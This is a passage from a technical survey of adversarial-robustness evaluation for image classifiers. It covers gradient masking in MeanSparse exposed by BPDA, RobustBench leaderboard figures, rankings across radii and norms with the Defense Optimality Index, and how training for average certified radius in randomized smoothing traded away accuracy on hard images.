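| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

The first two steps have no visible effect, and an attack that followed the true gradient would never have taken them. The substitute affects only which inputs the attack tries. The forward pass used the real operator, so the final result is a genuine adversarial example.

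Without the operator, the gap would be 2.5 − a, which also reaches zero at a = 2.5. MeanSparse has left the decision boundary where it was, but inside the band the gradient no longer points toward it. PGD would succeed here from a random start outside the band, but in a network with many features, some will probably start inside their bands whatever the starting point.

The operator can also move a decision boundary farther from an image or closer to it. If correct classification required a to stay below 2.2 instead of 2.5, the boundary would lie inside the band. The operator would hold the output at 2.0 until a passed 2.3, doubling the image's boundary distance from 0.1 to 0.2. Amini and colleagues hoped for this effect. The opposite happens to an image with a = 2.35 that the network classifies correctly only while the output stays above 2.1. Without MeanSparse the attacker has to lower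 a by 0.25, but with it 0.05 is enough, because the output drops to 2.0 when a reaches 2.3. Only an attack that can find adversarial examples beyond the flat region can measure which effect is larger across a whole test set.

### The scores before and after BPDA

The operator raised the AutoAttack score of all three ℓ∞ networks in the table below. RobustBench lists lower figures for the same three from both versions of APGD with BPDA:

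| Data set and base network | Base network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so MeanSparse appeared to make the first network robust on 157 more of them. BPDA then found adversarial examples for 218 images that AutoAttack had counted as robust. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60% for the first network, from 93.27% to 93.24% for the second, and from 75.22% to 75.13% for the CIFAR-100 network listed by RobustBench.

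The three networks gained between 1.0 and 2.1 points under AutoAttack but lost between 2.2 and 3.1 under BPDA, so all three ended up below their base. Three more MeanSparse networks in the model collection of Croce and colleagues are also below their base. On ImageNet, one has a robust accuracy of 58.92%, compared with 59.56% for its base, and another has 58.22%, compared with 58.48%. The third, for ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, has 84.33%, compared with 84.97%.

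The MeanSparse networks scored lower in all six comparisons, which suggests that the operator does slight harm, but the comparisons are a little unfair because testers ran additional attacks on these networks, and each extra attack can only lower a best known score. Extra attacks of another kind lowered eleven ordinary CIFAR-10 entries by at most 0.13 points, so the additional attacks probably account for only part of the usual shortfall of 0.3 to 0.6 points. They can't plausibly account for the 2.13 points that the second CIFAR-10 network lost. The safest conclusion is that MeanSparse gives no real gain in robust accuracy at these radii and sometimes reduces it.

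The figures with BPDA are still upper bounds, because a better substitute for the operator than the identity might lower them again.

### The case that the designers made

In addition to using AutoAttack, Amini and colleagues designed their own adaptive attack and reported separate results for Square and a 50-step PGD attack. They also tested at many radii besides the customary one.

This is more testing than many of the defences in the earlier re-evaluations had received, and each test addresses a reasonable doubt. The adaptive attack is the most relevant, but the paper contains no test with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in 2020, when most new defences had been tested with some adaptive attack but better-chosen ones still broke them.

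The other tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. PGD follows the same blocked gradient as APGD, however many steps it takes. Measuring at many radii doesn't help either, because a weak attack inflates the whole robustness curve.

Square doesn't use gradients, but on most CIFAR-10 networks it is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. It can therefore remain much weaker than the gradient-based attacks even after masking has reduced their success rates by two or three points. That would also explain why the leaderboard shows no reliability warning for the MeanSparse entries. The warning works for a defence like k-winners-take-all, where the gradient attacks fail badly enough for Square to outperform them.

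We can't infer intent from these figures. Someone who only wanted to defeat AutoAttack and someone who believed that the operator filters out perturbations could have run the same search for w and reported the same scores. The search is enough to produce the result because it keeps the width at which the attack performs worst, for whatever reason.

The inflation was also small. The 1.57-point gain was well within the range of a normal advance on the leaderboard, whereas Croce and Hein's worst cases in 2020 had been wrong by 30 points or more. Fourth place on the CIFAR-10 list is only 0.38 points ahead of fifth. Because real advances are this small, a defect that hides one image in fifty is enough to create a record.

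### Other entries with an added component

Only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries have a best known accuracy more than half a percentage point below their AutoAttack score. Two are the MeanSparse networks, and another is the k-winners-take-all network. The fourth is the network with a differential-equation block (a neural ODE), whose accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under adversarial examples made using its base network.

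Ranked by AutoAttack accuracy, the neural ODE network would still be fifth today, but its actual rank is sixteenth. When it appeared in 2021, no other entry had more than 66.58%, so it would have led by almost five points. As with MeanSparse, the designers had added a component to one of the strongest networks available, and the result was weaker than the base network. Of the two attacks that bypassed the component, BPDA replaces its gradient, and the other transfers examples from a network without it.

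Adding a component to a model does not always produce a false gain in robust accuracy. MixedNUTS combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy, which reaches 95.19%. Its designers ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack that lowered its robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%, and RobustBench ranks the model by the lower figure.

### A radius of 0.031

Seven CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES, have a note that they use a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255. Since 8/255 is about 0.03137, the 0.031 looks like simple rounding, and it corresponds to about 7.9/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, still gives its default radius as "0.031 (8/255)".

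It is unclear from the notes whether the smaller radius applies to training, testing or both. If it applies to testing, it gives a slight advantage. The adversarially trained network that Xu and colleagues measured lost 18 points between 4/255 and 8/255, or about 4.5 points per level, so reducing the radius by a tenth of a level would raise accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. That could still affect the order, because TRADES, at 53.08%, is 0.24 points ahead of a network with no such note.

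The difference would be larger for an attacker who had to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, because colour values would then be whole numbers and a limit of 7.9 levels would allow a change of only seven levels. AutoAttack has no such restriction, so this does not affect the leaderboard. The rounding is weak evidence of pressure on the fixed radius. It probably began as a convenience, and it matters only because fractions of a point separate so many entries.

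### The standing in 2026

On the April 2026 leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model is the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy. They trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 model is a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, with 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under a later attack called MALT. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the same two leaders in June 2026.

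The reversed record is still cited two years after the method appeared. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers and names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. That figure comes from the leaderboard's AutoAttack column, and sorting by that column still puts the same network first.

Bunzel's main point is about clean accuracy, the other number on the leaderboard. The leader classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, nearly six points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. The average gap across all 98 robust models is 12 points. RobustBench's own comparison network reaches 94.78%, which makes the leader's loss look like about one point.

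None of those 98 models is more recent than 2024, and the software library behind the leaderboard had not changed for five months when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded its state in August 2025. The top model on RobustBench therefore does not necessarily have the highest published robust accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, while the best ImageNet network in RobustBench's model collection has 59.68%.

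Other recent results fall outside the rules. *DIGN* (2026) describes a defence that adds random noise to its input and then filters the result, which the second condition excludes. On CIFAR-10 it reports 75.81% accuracy under a BPDA-style attack and 75.69% under Square, with a much smaller network than the leader's. The BPDA-style attack uses the real filter in the forward pass and the identity in the backward pass, as in the one-feature example.

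But that attack searches for a perturbation with the noise switched off, while the final test has it on, so the attack optimises against a slightly different network from the one it has to fool. It also takes only 20 steps and has no random start. The high score may be real, but a longer attack that averaged its gradients over the noise would test it better. Even that might not be enough, which is one reason Croce and colleagues give for excluding random defences.

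## Ranking thirty defences across many radii and norms

Each RobustBench list ranks its models at a single radius, and another radius might give a different order. The robustness curves of the five small networks that Risse and colleagues compared in 2020 often crossed, but those networks were much weaker than the models now on the leaderboard. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published what appears to be the largest test of whether rankings of strong models change with the radius. They estimated complete robustness curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 test images for each model and norm.

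Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the study covers ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change. RobustBench has no ranking for ℓ0 or ℓ1.

### Estimating the curve in one run

Scionis and colleagues used seven minimum-norm attacks, which directly estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. One is their own version of APGD. It estimates a starting radius by treating the boundary as flat, much as FAB does, then shrinks the radius during the search when a perturbation succeeds and increases it when one fails.

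Suppose an image's boundary is 10 levels away and the attack starts at 13. It might succeed at 13 and at 11, fail at 9, and succeed again at 10.2. The estimate would then be 10.2, which is slightly too high.

Different attacks work best on different images. If one attack needs 9 levels for the first image and 14 for the second, and another needs 11 and 10, the smallest known distances are 9 and 10. Scionis and colleagues call the curve built from these distances the attack frontier. It is the lowest robustness curve that a given pool of attacks can produce together.

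### How close the attacks come

The frontier idea comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, who used it in their comparison of 102 attacks, run on nine models. With a for the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ for the radius at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, the score is

optimality = (a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Take a model with 100% clean accuracy whose frontier reaches zero at 20 levels and has an area of 10. An attack that leaves an area of 12 has an optimality of (20 − 12)/(20 − 10), or 80%.

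On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

Cinà and colleagues traced the large gap under ℓ1 between two software libraries' versions of the same attack, APGD, to the number of random starts. Each attack had a limit of 2,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. One library's version used five starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying small radii. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97% under ℓ∞ with the DLR loss and 39.1% with cross-entropy. One version of another attack fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 42.9% of images even with no limit on the ℓ∞ perturbation, which suggests that the attack was faulty.

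In their 2025 paper on trust in robustness tests, Cinà and colleagues warn that a model certified with a poor attack may still be easy to fool. They expect this to matter more as regulation such as the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

Scionis and colleagues built each combination by starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding queries where they raised average optimality most per query, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

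That comparison is slightly biased against AutoAttack, because it was run at ten radii and the points were joined with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below one of these lines, the line overstates accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Scores at the standard radius avoid this problem. For ℓ∞, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average, with accuracies 0.2 points lower. For ℓ2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, with accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model, I3, where the combination lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 3. AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores were therefore close to those from a pool of newer attacks, but some of its ℓ2 scores on ImageNet were several points too high.

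### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues also define a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest estimated boundary distance that any model in the pool achieves. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

DOI = area under the model's robustness curve / area under the defence frontier

In the ten-image example, Model A's images are all 9 levels from the boundary, while Model B has seven at 20 levels and three at 6. The defence frontier therefore has seven distances of 20 and three of 9, and its area is their mean, 16.7. Model A has a DOI of 9/16.7, or 54%, and Model B has 15.8/16.7, or 95%, although Model A ranks higher on robust accuracy at 8/255.

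Ranking by DOI gives the same order as ranking by mean boundary distance, because the area under a model's curve equals that mean and every model's area is divided by the same number. Adding a model can change the other models' scores but not their order. If all ten images were 30 levels from a third model's boundary, Model A's DOI would fall to 30% and Model B's to 53%.

As Scionis and colleagues say, the index ranks models without a reference radius, but it gives equal weight to every radius up to the largest distance that any model achieves on any image. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended the mean or median distance in 2019 as the most useful single number for attacks without a size limit.

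### How far the rankings moved

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten radii per norm. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across those radii. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

On CIFAR-10, for example, the ℓ2 curves cross for C19, trained for ℓ∞, and C9, trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. At the usual radius of 0.5, C19 has 71.1% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%. Although these scores alone give no reason to expect it, C9 moves ahead at larger radii and has a slightly higher DOI, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

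*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) provides an older example under ℓ∞. They tested 16 defences with 15 attacks and found that TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training at a radius of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. Because of such reversals, they "strongly advise" researchers to report curves. However, these radii are about 13/255 and 38/255, so the crossing lies far outside the range that most papers consider. The attacks also predate AutoAttack, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

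### How often the standard radius gives a different order

The rank changes across ten radii sound alarming, but they don't show how misleading the standard radius is. A more direct test is to take each pair of models and check whether the one with the higher AutoAttack score at the standard radius also has the higher DOI. The scores that Scionis and colleagues published give these counts, leaving out pairs with equal AutoAttack scores:

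| Data set and norm | Standard radius | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 5 of 189 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 31 of 190 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 3 of 185 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40 | 1 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3 | 1 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 of 45 |

Overall, the two rankings disagree on about 6% of pairs. They are nearly identical for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the threat model used for most of the field's results. There, C6 rises from third to first, C17 and C20 swap places, and every other pair with different scores at 8/255 stays in the same order.

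On ImageNet under ℓ∞, I3 drops from first to fourth and I1 overtakes I2. I3 had only a narrow lead at 4/255, with 53.9% against 53.8% for I9, a difference of one image in 1,000.

Scionis and colleagues observed only one ℓ∞ pair that changed order beyond the standard radius, I1 and I3. At 4/255, I3 leads by 8.7 points, but I1 does better at larger radii. The DOI scores suggest a few more such pairs. C6, for instance, is 1.3 points behind C4 and C19 at 8/255 but has nearly 5% more area than either, so it must be ahead at some other radii, most likely larger ones.

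### Models trained for different norms

Most of the ℓ2 disagreement on CIFAR-10 comes from two models. C8, trained for ℓ1, ranks 14th at the standard radius but third by DOI, and C9 moves from 16th to seventh. At least one of them is in 20 of the 31 reversed pairs, and no other model moves more than four places. Among the 12 models trained for ℓ∞, only 8 of 66 pairs change order.

The CIFAR-10 pool mixes defences trained for five threat models, which makes their robust accuracy curves more likely to cross. A leaderboard for a single norm consists mostly of defences trained for that norm, so accuracy at the standard radius is a better guide to the rest of the curve.

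Pooling cannot explain the changes on ImageNet, because all ten of those models were trained for ℓ∞. But the count for each model is the gap between its best and worst ranks across the ten radii, so one unusual radius can produce a large gap. Nine of the radii are percentiles of the boundary distances. If a model misclassifies 10% of clean images, the 10th percentile of its distances is zero, so the smallest radii may be close to zero. The order at such radii mostly reflects clean accuracy, which leaderboards already list separately. At the largest radii, the models classify few images correctly, so a handful of images can decide the order.

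The sample size also adds some noise. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparisons between models on the same images are somewhat more precise, but C6's deficit of 1.3 points at 8/255 could still be due to chance.

The curves are also a partial test of helper-based adversarial training, which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed to reduce excess margin. Their ℓ∞ network, C10, has 57.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost the same as C3's 57.9%, but its DOI is lower, at 70.7% against 74.5%. The method may have reduced robustness beyond the training radius, but many other differences between the two networks could also explain the lower DOI. Their ℓ2 network, C11, shows no sign of such a loss, since it ranks first under ℓ2 both at the standard radius and by DOI.

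### Changing the norm

A change of norm makes far more difference than a change of radius. These are AutoAttack accuracies for five of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Trained for | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
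| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C6 has the highest ℓ∞ DOI of all 20 models, but an ℓ1 attacker can fool it on more than nine images in ten. With an ℓ1 radius of 12, the attacker can change almost every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level, or move 12 values across the full range from 0 to 255. ℓ∞ training at 8/255 covers only changes of up to eight levels per value, so it offers no protection against large changes to a few values.

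By contrast, C16 ranks first under ℓ0, with a DOI of 72.2%, but has no measurable robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius.

Training for several norms at once does not guarantee the best overall result. C11, which was trained for ℓ2 alone, beats the multi-norm C9 at all three radii in the table. But C9 uses an older method, so this doesn't show that training for several norms is pointless.

Part of the conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it is for a simple problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong value, which usually equals the label, and many weak values, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label.

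Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sum is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by 0.04 shifts the average sum to −200 and defeats this classifier, but barely affects the strong value. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong value from +1 to −1, but can change the sum by at most 2.

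A classifier that relies on the strong value is therefore vulnerable to the ℓ1 attack, and one that relies on the weak values is vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate of always guessing the same class. They caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several perturbation types usually increased error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with models trained for each type separately. The increase was much larger for the MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It reached only 52% accuracy under gradient-free attacks, partly because training had led to gradient masking.

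### Scores for several attacks at once

A common way to combine norms is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation in every norm. *S2O* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the model's lowest single-norm accuracy. It can be much lower, because attacks in different norms may succeed on different images. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 for a model with 28.40% accuracy under ℓ1, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

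Union accuracy still depends on the choice of radii, one for each of the three norms. *S2O* reports it first with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, then with 8/255 and 1.5. The ℓ1 radius is 12 in both cases.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG compression.

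Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to compare. Dai and colleagues therefore divided each accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically against the same attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × model's accuracy / specialist's accuracy

A model with 30% accuracy against an attack on which the specialist has 60% gets a ratio of 50. The best average ratio over all 180 attacks was 67.76. When each model was scored by its lowest ratio instead, the best result was 3.30. Since the specialist cannot exceed 100% accuracy, the model with that score has at most 3.3% accuracy against the attack that gave this ratio, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

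The model with the best average score was trained for three norms and has 88.87% clean accuracy, while the model with the best worst-case score was trained against a measure of visual similarity and has 72.47%. Training a model of the second kind for longer raised its average ratio but lowered its worst ratio, mainly because of elastic distortions.

The worst case is more relevant to security because an attacker who can choose freely will use whatever works best. But the worst-case score depends on an arbitrary list of attacks, just as accuracy at a single radius depends on an arbitrary radius. A single attack out of 180 can determine the score, and adding a new type of attack could lower it for every model.

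Dai and colleagues also measured how abruptly accuracy changes between an attack used in training and another of almost the same difficulty. In their example, robustness should hardly change when a model trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.50 is tested at 0.51. A model like Model A would do badly on this measure if its boundaries lay just past the training radius. Ranking models by average ratio does not reflect how they differ on this measure. The model with the best average ratio scored 1,901, where lower is better, compared with 458 for the runner-up, which was trained for ℓ2 alone.

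### Areas that reward confidence

An area can also mislead if the height of the curve is something other than accuracy. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed an index called adversarial hypervolume, which replaces accuracy with confidence. For each image it is approximately

(1/ε) · ∫ F(r) dr, from r = 0 to ε

where F(r) is the smallest gap that an attack of size r can leave between the probability of the correct class and that of the likeliest wrong class. F(r) is zero once the attack succeeds.

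A network can raise this index by becoming more confident, without moving any decision boundary. If two networks have the same boundary distances but one has gaps of 0.9 where the other has 0.3, the more confident network has a much higher index but the same robust accuracy.

Something like this seems to have happened in Guo and colleagues' own experiments. When they removed synthetic images from the training data, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the index rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They suggest over-confidence as the reason and conclude that both measures are necessary. The index also ranks a network with 61.77% robust accuracy above one with 72.35%. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, it does not measure robustness beyond 8/255.

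The DOI avoids the confidence problem because it uses only distances, but a model can score high and still have a weak region in its curve, as Model B does. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger at small or large perturbations, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose. Averages of certified radii combine the radii in a similar way, but use proven distances instead of estimated ones.

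### Dependence on the pool and the attacks

DOI scores from different pools are not comparable, because each pool has its own defence frontier. Scionis and colleagues released their pool of models so that others can use the same frontier. Stronger attacks can raise a model's score. C9's ℓ0 DOI rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the query budget increased from 4,000 to 12,000. The extra queries could only lower C9's curve, but they lowered the defence frontier by proportionally more. The rankings were stable, with the same strict order at all three query budgets in six of the eight combinations of data set and norm.

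They also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, testers can reject the new model, since further queries can only lower its curve. They illustrate this with C9 and C6 under ℓ∞. The argument holds if the established model's curve is accurate, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

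All seven attacks use gradients and full access to the network, so a defence that masks its gradients would get an inflated DOI. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square, which doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues state that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Computing the frontier requires only a distance for each image, so they propose adding gradient-free attacks to the pool, along with patches and other changes that the four norms describe poorly.

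## The average certified radius and how training exploited it

Gradient masking can inflate the DOI but not certified radii, which are computed from proofs instead of attacks. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of these radii over a test set. It requires no reference ε, and from 2020 researchers used it to rank one family of defences. Many of the training methods that raised the ACR also lowered accuracy on hard images.

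### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved robustness for classifiers that decide by a vote. Randomised smoothing runs any classifier f on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. The noise shifts each colour value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Common values of σ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on the 0-to-1 colour scale, so the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

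Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, the result of the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1, a p_A of 84.1% with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning class keeps a share of

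Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

which falls to one half when the length of δ reaches R. Every other f keeps at least as many votes. The argument assumes nothing about the structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size.

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which they use in place of p_A. With their error rate of α = 0.001, a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes an estimate that takes less compute.

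The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. For n = 100,000 it is about 0.99993, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

### One number for curves that cross

In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have large certified radii and used the average certified radius (ACR) as a measure of success. ACR averages the radius over all images, counting it as zero for any image that is not classified correctly. They explained that without an average, two models are hard to compare unless one has higher certified accuracy at every radius.

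Their own results on CIFAR-10 had this problem. At σ = 0.25, MACER certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.5, against 57% for SmoothAdv, which adapts adversarial training to smoothed classifiers. At a radius of 0.75, SmoothAdv led by 47% to 43%. MACER had the higher ACR, at 0.556 against 0.538.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the model and claimed a new record. Seven of those ten based that claim on a higher ACR alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

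### A classifier that ignores the image

ACR can be high for a classifier that has learned nothing. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class. The other has a p_A of 0.9 for the correct class on every image, so its vote is always correct.

With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier's score follows in four steps:

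1. For the half of the images that belong to its class, all 50 copies get the correct answer.
2. The lower bound on p_A for these images is 0.001^(1/50), or about 0.871.
3. Their certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.871), or about 1.13.
4. The other half contribute zero, so the average is about 0.565.

The second classifier gets about 45 of the 50 copies right. That supports a lower bound of only about 0.71 and a radius of 0.544, so the constant classifier wins. The order then changes twice as the number of copies grows:

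| Noisy copies per image | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. The other classifier's score can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's score has no upper limit. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, although it is wrong on half of the images.

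Sun and colleagues prove the general result. With K classes, at least 1/K of the images belong to the most common one, so a classifier that always predicts it has an ACR of at least

(σ / K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

where N is the number of copies. This exceeds any chosen value if N is large enough.

However, the score grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would score only 0.38, well below any properly trained network. It would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image to match the record of 0.844 described below. No one could top a ranking this way, but the scores of real networks also rise steeply as their votes become nearly certain.

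### What a better vote is worth

With 100,000 copies and σ = 1, raising an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its certified radius by about 0.7, from about 2.3 to 3.0. Raising another image's p_A from 0 to 0.76 also adds about 0.7. The rise from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing, because the radius is zero until the correct class has a majority.

The reward for a small increase in p_A is the slope of the radius formula:

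dR/dp_A = σ / φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) )

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which is about 0.40 in the middle and very low in the tails. The slope is therefore 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99, about 300σ at 0.999, and above 1,000σ close to the 3.8σ limit.

The certificates are still correct, since an image with a radius of 3.0 withstands larger perturbations than one with 2.3. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 may also be hard, because it means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this. Experiments were needed to determine whether training had raised ACR at the expense of hard images.

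### Accuracy lost on hard images

They compared published methods with Gaussian training, the basic approach of training on noisy images. The table below gives certified accuracy at several radii on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. CAT-RS has the highest ACR of the previously published methods, and the last column is the new method described in the next part.

| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
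|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.50 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| 1.00 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.50 | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |

CAT-RS correctly classifies about six fewer images per hundred than Gaussian training, but it certifies nearly three times as many at a radius of 1.5, and its ACR is 35% higher. The published methods left more images with a p_A near zero and more with one near one, and the pattern also appeared on ImageNet.

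Some of these methods treat hard images differently by design. MACER applies its robustness loss only to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right, and MMA training has a similar restriction. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced CAT-RS, which sets the number of noisy copies used for an image based on how many the network classifies correctly. If the network gets two of four right, CAT-RS trains on about two copies, the ones with the lowest loss. It adds a worst-case loss only when all the copies count as correct.

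Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy images (those with p_A above 0.5) and hard images affect the network's parameters. The average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times that from a hard one under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS. The ratio was 0.78 for Consistency and about 1 for two other methods. All the other published methods they measured therefore gave easy images more relative weight than Gaussian training did, but to very different degrees.

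These results show a trade-off that can't be seen from ACR alone. Some users would accept it, and someone who expects perturbations of length 1.5 should prefer CAT-RS. But Sun and colleagues point out that in face recognition, a model could have a high ACR while consistently failing on some difficult faces.

### A record from easy images

To test whether attention to easy images was enough to raise ACR, they made three changes to Gaussian training:

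- **Discarding hard images.** After 60 or 70 of 150 epochs, training drops every image with a p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This left 91% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
- **Repeating easy images.** Every ten epochs, training estimates each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and shows images with larger radii more often. By their formula, the easiest images appear up to about 1.6 times as often as the hardest.
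- **Making the noise adversarial.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, PGD changes the direction of the noise, but not its length, until the network fails or the attack runs out of steps. Copies that already fool the network stay as they are.

The result was the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels:

| σ | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
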